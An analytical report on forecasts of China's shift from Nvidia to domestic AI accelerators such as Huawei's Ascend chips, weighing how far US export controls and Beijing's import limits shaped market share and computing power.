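The forecasts below all describe China's progress in replacing foreign AI chips, but the markets and units differ. An asterisk marks a calculated figure.

| Source | What it measures | 2025 | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Units of all data-center accelerators | 41% | about 62% in the first half* | – |
| TrendForce in June, from Deng | AI server market | 66%* | 79%* | – |
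| TrendForce in August | High-end AI chips | – | nearly 90% | – |
| DIGITIMES in July, from Li | AI chips, not defined further | – | more than 50% | – |
| Morgan Stanley in October, from 东方财富网 | Self-sufficiency in AI chips | 35% | 45% | 68% in 2027, 77% in 2028, 95% in 2030 |

The 90% forecast comes from TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), which applies it only to high-end chips and calls H200 shipments to China highly uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* omits "high-end" from its headline and puts the forecast beside a table showing 4 million accelerators for 2025. The table is labeled as TrendForce data, but its main figures match IDC's.

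Combining the two forecasts gives an impossible result. Chinese companies would need to ship 90% of the 4.76 million accelerators IDC expects in 2026, or 4.28 million. They shipped about 1.25 million in the first half, which leaves 3.03 million for the second, more than IDC expects from all vendors together. TrendForce must be leaving out many of the cheaper or unofficial Nvidia products that IDC counts.

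TrendForce's June figures combine Chinese chip suppliers with internet companies' own chips, and Deng doesn't say whether the figures are shares of servers, chips or spending. The rise from 79% in June to nearly 90% in August could reflect a narrower market, lower expectations for the H200, or both. DIGITIMES's figure of more than 50% is consistent with IDC's count, but it is low enough to be consistent with most of the other estimates too.

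Morgan Stanley's 45% self-sufficiency figure for 2026 is the lowest, although the bank is very optimistic about later years. 东方财富网 doesn't define self-sufficiency. If the bank measures it by value, 45% would match IDC's 62% of units, provided Chinese chips cost half as much as foreign ones on average. The bank may also be dividing Chinese supply by everything Chinese companies want to buy, including chips they can't get. Market share leaves out this unmet demand, so it is higher in a shortage.

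*China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a slower forecast for advanced-node chips as a whole, with self-sufficiency reaching 66% by 2035. That category also includes phone processors and CPUs, so China could approach Morgan Stanley's 95% for AI chips much earlier if it used most of its advanced-node capacity for AI.

### What 4.8 million chips in 2027 would take

Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to ship 4.8 million AI chips in 2027, as advanced capacity and domestic HBM both improve. The brokerage BOCOM International assumes 5 million for similar reasons (王, 2026, *科技行业：2027年AI增长能见度上升*). The table shows how many chips like the Ascend 950 China could make from different numbers of wafers, assuming an 80% packaging yield and no limit on memory.

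| Wafers a month for AI chips | 20% yield | 35% yield | 50% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.9 million | 1.6 million | 2.4 million |
| 18,000 | 2.4 million | 4.2 million | 6.0 million |
| 30,000 | 4.0 million | 7.1 million | 10.1 million |

With the 18,000 wafers that Morgan Stanley once gave as SMIC's maximum for 2027, a yield of 40% would be enough to make 4.8 million chips. Index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips* reports that the bank has separately forecast Chinese yields of about 50%. The 4.8 million figure is therefore plausible in terms of silicon supply.

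Memory is the harder part. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Chinese chipmakers together will have enough domestic HBM for about 310,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each in 2026. Chips are finished five months after their memory wafers are started, so those finished in 2027 would use wafers started between August 2026 and July 2027. If CXMT expands steadily to the 55,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects by the end of 2027, it will start about 3.6 times as many wafers for 2027's chips as for 2026's. That would be enough for about 1.1 million chips, or 2.2 million if CXMT's HBM capacity is twice as large, as Borecraft's figure suggests.

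Chips without HBM could make up some of the difference. Another 750,000 950PRs and a similar number of cheap cards would bring the lower estimate to about 2.6 million. To reach 4.8 million, China would need a much faster expansion of HBM, much better HBM yields, a lot more smuggling, or many more chips with slower memory. Some of these would increase the number of chips more than the useful computing power.

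SMIC expects the AI chip supply chain to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Zhao thinks supply and demand for memory chips will not balance until mid-to-late 2028 (RYT9, *SMIC มองอุตสาหกรรม AI ยังอยู่ช่วงเริ่มต้น*). Huawei has nevertheless moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027 (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). The earlier date suggests that the design is ready, but Huawei could still be short of memory for the chip.

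Morgan Stanley's forecast of 95% for 2030 is easier to believe than its 68% for 2027, because memory makers have more time to build factories. In an optimistic scenario by Epoch AI, China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei alone could then produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from just under 1 million made with Chinese HBM in 2028.

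### How earlier forecasts turned out

Bernstein forecast early in 2026 that Nvidia's share would fall from 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026. On IDC's count, that forecast has already failed, because 8% of 4.76 million is about 380,000 chips and Nvidia shipped 678,000 in the first half alone. Bernstein was measuring a narrower market, since IDC put Nvidia's 2025 share at 55%, but scaling the forecast up in the same proportion gives only 11%, far below Nvidia's 34% in the first half. Bernstein was right, though, that sales of Nvidia's main data-center chips would collapse.

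Forecasts of Chinese manufacturing, by contrast, have been too high. CSIS's sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7-nanometer wafers a month by the end of 2025. Wccftech calculated that this could yield 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month, even if only 20% of the chips worked. Two months after that deadline, Nikkei's sources put the whole country's output below 20,000 wafers a month. Huawei shipped an average of about 95,000 Ascend chips of all kinds a month in the first half of 2026.

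Morgan Stanley has changed its forecast for 2030 several times. Index.vn reported an earlier forecast of 76% self-sufficiency in a $51 billion market. According to 杨's *大摩重磅报告：GPU与XPU，谁将胜出？*, by mid-2026 the bank expected Chinese chips to take about 70% of a $91 billion market. The share was lower, but the implied sales of Chinese chips rose from $39 billion to $64 billion. In October the bank raised the share to 95%. Because the forecast share rose 25 percentage points in a few months, it is better evidence of how fast expectations are changing than of what China will produce in 2030.

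## Did US export controls cause the shift?

US export controls cut Nvidia's sales in China and probably left Chinese companies with less computing power than they would otherwise have bought. Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking is harder to judge, because the US restricted both chips and the tools for making them. Since August 2025, Beijing has also kept out many of the Nvidia chips that the US was willing to license. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) lists both governments' policies as reasons for Nvidia's decline but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

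### Jensen Huang's case

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the US gave Huawei a market that Nvidia was winning. "We went from 95% market share to 0%," he said in an October 2025 interview (quoted in Ma 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). He said he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea.

Huang also worries that the controls strengthen Huawei. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips buy Huawei's, which helps pay for Huawei's next generation. Their engineers then write software for Ascend, which makes Ascend easier for other customers to adopt. Huang says about half of the world's AI researchers are in China, so the software they write affects which chips people use elsewhere. "The platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally," he told investors in May 2025, according to CRN's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang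 Decries US Export Curbs*. By spring 2026 he was saying that the policy had "already largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

Some later events fit this argument. Shipments by Nvidia's competitors in China nearly doubled in a year, and DeepSeek published Ascend versions of software it had first written for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek would have had much less reason to do this if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

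The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) adds that American chip companies need foreign sales to pay for their research. This argument is weaker for Nvidia at present because the company can fund its research without China. A Chinese market of $50 billion a year is about 12% of Nvidia's annualized data-center revenue for the quarter to October 2026.

### What the 95% and the $50 billion refer to

Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia's market share was about 95% "before the export control banned Nvidia out of China," ABC News reported. He could mean the period before the first AI chip rule in October 2022 or before the H20 license requirement in April 2025. If he was counting units of all accelerators, IDC's figures rule out the later date, because they imply Nvidia had about 64% in the first half of 2025.

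Outside figures give some support for the earlier date. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of China's AI computing power before the controls at 90%. BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'* puts its former share at around 70%, but doesn't give a date or define the market. Huang's claim is therefore reasonable if read as "about 90% in 2022", but that is a share of computing power, so it can't be compared directly with IDC's 34% of units.

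Huang's 0% figure is accurate only for Nvidia's main data-center chips. IDC's figures imply that about a million Nvidia accelerators of all kinds reached Chinese data centers in the half-year when he gave it.

The $50 billion figure is Nvidia's forecast for the whole Chinese AI accelerator market, not an estimate of sales it had already lost. In May 2025 Colette Kress, its finance chief, told investors that the company believed the market would "grow to nearly $50 billion" (Fortune (2025)). Nvidia would have had to share that market with Chinese companies.

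Nvidia expected the H20 requirement to cost it $10.5 billion in revenue (Sternlicht 2025, *Nvidia’s CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion*). *Nvidia Earnings* (Colello 2025) splits this into $2.5 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and $8.0 billion in the next. At $8.0 billion a quarter, Nvidia would have lost $32 billion in a year, but that may be too high because Chinese companies had been buying extra H20s in case the US banned them.

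Huawei also gained only part of the market Nvidia lost, since it accounted for less than half of the additional accelerators that Nvidia's competitors supplied over the year.

Huang has since put more weight on giving the US priority. In his written testimony of December 3, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he repeats that the world's AI should run on American technology, but also says that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The statement includes neither the 95% nor the $50 billion figure.

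### The case for the controls

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was always going to replace Nvidia if it could. China's national chip plan and its "Made in China 2025" program both promoted domestic chips years before the 2022 rules. Huawei was already selling the Ascend 910, then made by TSMC in Taiwan, in 2019. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors strict controls, expects China to build up its own chip industry whatever the US does.

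This history doesn't fully rebut Huang's argument. Despite the plans and the Ascend 910, Nvidia still had about 90% of the market three years later, so government ambition alone had not led many buyers to switch. The US also began cutting Huawei off from American technology in 2019, so some US controls were already in place before 2022.

The manufacturing argument is stronger. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire argues that Huawei can't replace Nvidia because it can't make enough chips, not because demand is too low. He estimated that even on very aggressive assumptions about its output, Huawei would produce 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

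| Huawei's AI chips | McGuire's middle case | McGuire's aggressive case | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 812,000 shipped in China (IDC) |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 572,000 shipped in the first half (IDC) |

Huawei's 2025 total matched the aggressive case of 800,000 chips, which McGuire described as double the highest public estimates. It was also four times what the US Commerce Department had expected from all of China. McGuire's conclusion still holds despite the error, because he had already calculated the result for that many chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* similarly estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it couldn't get foreign memory.

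These percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output, most of which was never going to China. They are good evidence that Huawei can't soon compete with Nvidia globally, but they are little help in judging whether Huawei can supply its home market.

Not all supporters think the controls can hold indefinitely. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from 2025, says the controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. On that view, the controls could be working even as Huawei grows, provided it would have grown faster without them.

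### What happened when H20 sales opened and closed

IDC's half-year figures and Nvidia's accounts give a rough sequence. The shipment figures for 2025 are calculated from IDC's growth rates and yearly totals.

| | Access to Nvidia's main legal chips | Nvidia's Hopper sales to China | Nvidia's accelerators | Other vendors' accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | H20 without a license until April 9 | $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 27, then no H20 sales | 1.21 million | 0.69 million |
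| Second half of 2025 | US licensed the H20 from August; Beijing discouraged it | about $50 million of H20s by October 26 | 0.99 million | 1.12 million |
| First half of 2026 | US also licensed the H200; Beijing let in very few | none to April 26, then less than $0.89 billion to July 26 | 0.68 million | 1.33 million |

The clearest evidence of a US effect comes from April to July 2025. Nvidia's H20 sales to China fell from billions of dollars to nothing as soon as the US required a license. Beijing raised no known objection to the chip until July 31, and no other event explains such a sudden stop.

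The reopening in August had almost no effect. If US policy had been the only obstacle, sales should have recovered.

Domestic shipments rose by about 420,000 in the second half of 2025, after the H20 disappeared, but the April rule can't have caused much extra production that quickly. New chips take months to make, and Huawei was still using stockpiled parts. According to McGuire, TSMC had illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, enough for up to 1.2 million Ascend 910Cs at two dies per chip and an 80% packaging yield. Losing the H20 may have made buyers more willing to take Chinese chips, but most of those chips would probably have been made without the rule.

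Growth in domestic shipments slowed after Trump allowed H200 sales to China, but that isn't evidence of competition from Nvidia, since hardly any H200s arrived before July. IDC's figures can't show which chips buyers would have chosen, because they don't include any recent half-year in which Chinese companies could freely buy large numbers of good Nvidia chips while Huawei was producing at its current scale.

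### Beijing's import limits

Chinese companies wanted the H200 when the US allowed it. They had reportedly ordered more than 2 million, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Buyers exaggerate orders in a shortage, but even a quarter of that would have been close to the 572,000 chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026.

Nvidia's revenue implies that it delivered at most about 165,000 licensed Hopper chips between late April and late October 2026, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. US licensing partly explains the low number, since officials approved only some of the chips that companies applied for. But Beijing also held up the approved chips for months, so China's import limits were probably the tighter restriction on the H200 in the first half of 2026.

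McGuire considers China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips from the US. The timing partly supports this, because Trump approved the much faster H200 within months. But Beijing then held back the H200 too. Unless it was waiting for Blackwells, bargaining poorly explains why it kept refusing chips after a large US concession.

Fear of dependence explains the second refusal better. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, describes one camp that wanted the best available GPUs to speed up China's AI and another that feared becoming dependent again. The second camp's main example was the H20, which was legal to sell until the US suddenly withdrew it. That camp gained another example in November 2026, when Nvidia decided to stop shipping the H200.

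The effects of Beijing's limits can't be fully separated from those of US policy. Chinese officials had wanted domestic chips for years, but US controls made Nvidia a less reliable supplier and strengthened the case for refusing its products. If the US had never restricted the H20, Beijing might still have favored Huawei, but it would have had more trouble persuading companies to give up a better chip.

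The industry ministry's willingness to approve the RTX PRO 5500 suggests that Beijing's limits also depend on how short of chips China is. The US has never allowed Blackwell data-center chips into China, so Beijing's policy doesn't explain their absence from the legal market. Demand for smuggled ones suggests that many companies would buy them legally if they could.

### Why market share can't settle the question

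Any estimate of how much US export controls affected Nvidia's 34% share depends on assumptions about what Nvidia and its competitors would have sold without them. The table below applies several such assumptions to the first half of 2026. It uses Nvidia's estimate of $8.0 billion in lost H20 sales per quarter and a price of $12,000 per chip, which together imply that Nvidia would have sold another 1.33 million H20s in the half-year.

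| | Nvidia | Other vendors | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC's count | 0.68 million | 1.33 million | 34% |
| Nvidia ships as many chips as a year earlier | 1.21 million | 1.33 million | 48% |
| Nvidia sells 1.33 million more H20s | 2.01 million | 1.33 million | 60% |
| The same, but half of the H20s replace competitors' chips | 2.01 million | 0.66 million | 75% |

Losing the H20 lowered Nvidia's share by 14 to 41 percentage points, depending on the assumption. The estimate in the last line is probably too high, because chips were in short supply and many buyers would have bought both H20s and Chinese chips. The 60% may also be somewhat high, since companies with enough H20s would have bought fewer gaming cards. If they had bought 340,000 fewer, Nvidia's share would have been about 56%.

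The calculation covers only the H20. Without any export controls, Chinese companies could also have bought H100s from 2022 and Blackwells from 2024, and Huawei could have kept using TSMC's factories. Both Nvidia and Huawei would then have had better products to sell in China.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

US restrictions on Nvidia's chips give Chinese chipmakers more customers, while restrictions on chipmaking machines, memory and foreign factories limit how many chips they can make. Much of what Huang and McGuire each say can be true, because Huang is arguing about customers and McGuire about production.

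The best available evidence on innovation comes from an older policy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 US rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 before it took effect. This allowed the researchers to compare Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones:

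Effect = change at companies that lost access − change at companies that kept it

Events that affected both groups equally, such as China's general growth, cancel out in this comparison. Companies that had bought controlled products raised their research spending by 49% and filed 41% more patent applications than the comparison implies they otherwise would have. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products, which were in a position more like Huawei's today, filed more than four times as many patent applications related to those products.

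That supports Huang's view of how companies respond to controls, but it doesn't measure the effect on AI chips. Officials dropped products partly because other countries sold them, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected research. Liu and colleagues checked their results with other statistical methods, which reduces this concern. The bigger problem is that more patents don't necessarily mean more chips, because Huawei can do much more research and still lack the memory and working dies it needs to ship more accelerators. Controls can also hold research back, for example when Chinese engineers lose American partners.

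*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), written for the European Commission's research service, studies the recent chip controls directly. It compares monthly exports of controlled and uncontrolled products from 2017 to August 2024.

| | Estimated change in exports to China |
|---|---|
| Chips from the US | −21% |
| Chipmaking equipment from the US | no statistically significant change |
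| Chipmaking equipment from other countries | +66% |
| – from the EU | +139% |
| – from Japan | +65% |

Chinese companies bought about $11.5 billion a year in extra chipmaking equipment from other countries. They apparently turned to suppliers whose sales the US didn't fully restrict, in case tighter rules followed. The controls could therefore have unintentionally raised Chinese output in later years. But the trade categories also include equipment for older chips, so not all of it helped Huawei or SMIC make AI processors.

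The 21% is not an estimate of Nvidia's losses either, because it covers many kinds of chips and only exports from the US, while Nvidia's manufacturer makes the company's main data-center chips in Taiwan. Bonnet and colleagues found that Taiwan was the only other exporter whose sales to China fell for both chips and equipment.

China's progress in older chips suggests that much of the growth would have happened without the controls. The US mostly left those chips alone, but Chinese capacity to make them grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. China now has about half of the world's capacity for older chips. The comparison is imperfect because some buyers chose Chinese chips to protect themselves against future controls, though they were also responding to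 government pressure and improving products.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) notes that few studies have measured how controls affect the finances of the Chinese companies they target. Most likely, chip controls increased the demand for Chinese accelerators and the effort to build them, while controls on tools and memory kept output well below what that demand would have supported.

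### Whether the controls limited China's computing power

Chinese chipmakers' share of the market can rise while total computing power falls. The table estimates how much computing power China would have had in the first half of 2026 if Nvidia had delivered the 2 million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered, spread evenly over a year. It adds 1 million H200s to the middle estimates for those six months, and all figures are in H100-equivalents. "Other Chinese companies" covers T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon.

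| | Middle estimate | With 1 million more H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 390,000 | 1,390,000 |
| Huawei | 330,000 | 330,000 |
| Other Chinese companies | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| Total | 785,000 | 1,785,000 |
| Huawei's share | 42% | 18% |

Without US export controls, Huawei's share would have been less than half as large, but Chinese data centers would have received more than twice as much computing power. Smuggling would probably have fallen, which would make the gain in computing power somewhat smaller.

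Think tanks made similar calculations before the US allowed H200 sales. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the number of chips sold mattered more than whether the US allowed any sales. It cited an Institute for Progress estimate that, without restrictions, China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year. The institute also estimated that the US would acquire 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, but 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted H200 sales. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in a single year until at least 2028.

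All of these scenarios assumed that Beijing would let the chips in. It blocked or delayed most of them, so it is partly responsible for the 2026 shortfall. The US was mainly responsible in earlier years, for example through the H20 requirement. The H20's fast memory makes it useful for running models at scale, which is why David Feith of the Hudson Institute considers blocking it a step in the right direction. Without the H20, the accelerators sold in China in early 2026 probably had less total memory bandwidth than those sold a year earlier.

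Smuggling and foreign rentals weakened the limit but didn't remove it, because buyers paid more for smuggled chips and couldn't rely on the supply. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions. At that price, the same budget would buy about 63% as much computing power.

Without the controls, Chinese companies might also have had different AI budgets. They spend much less than American companies: Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Researchers disagree about why. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, blames limited capital as well as the controls. McGuire thinks spending is low mainly because the companies can't get enough chips. The reported H200 orders support McGuire's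 explanation, since 2 million chips at $20,000 each would have cost $40 billion, but neither Beijing nor Nvidia ever required the companies to pay for all of them.
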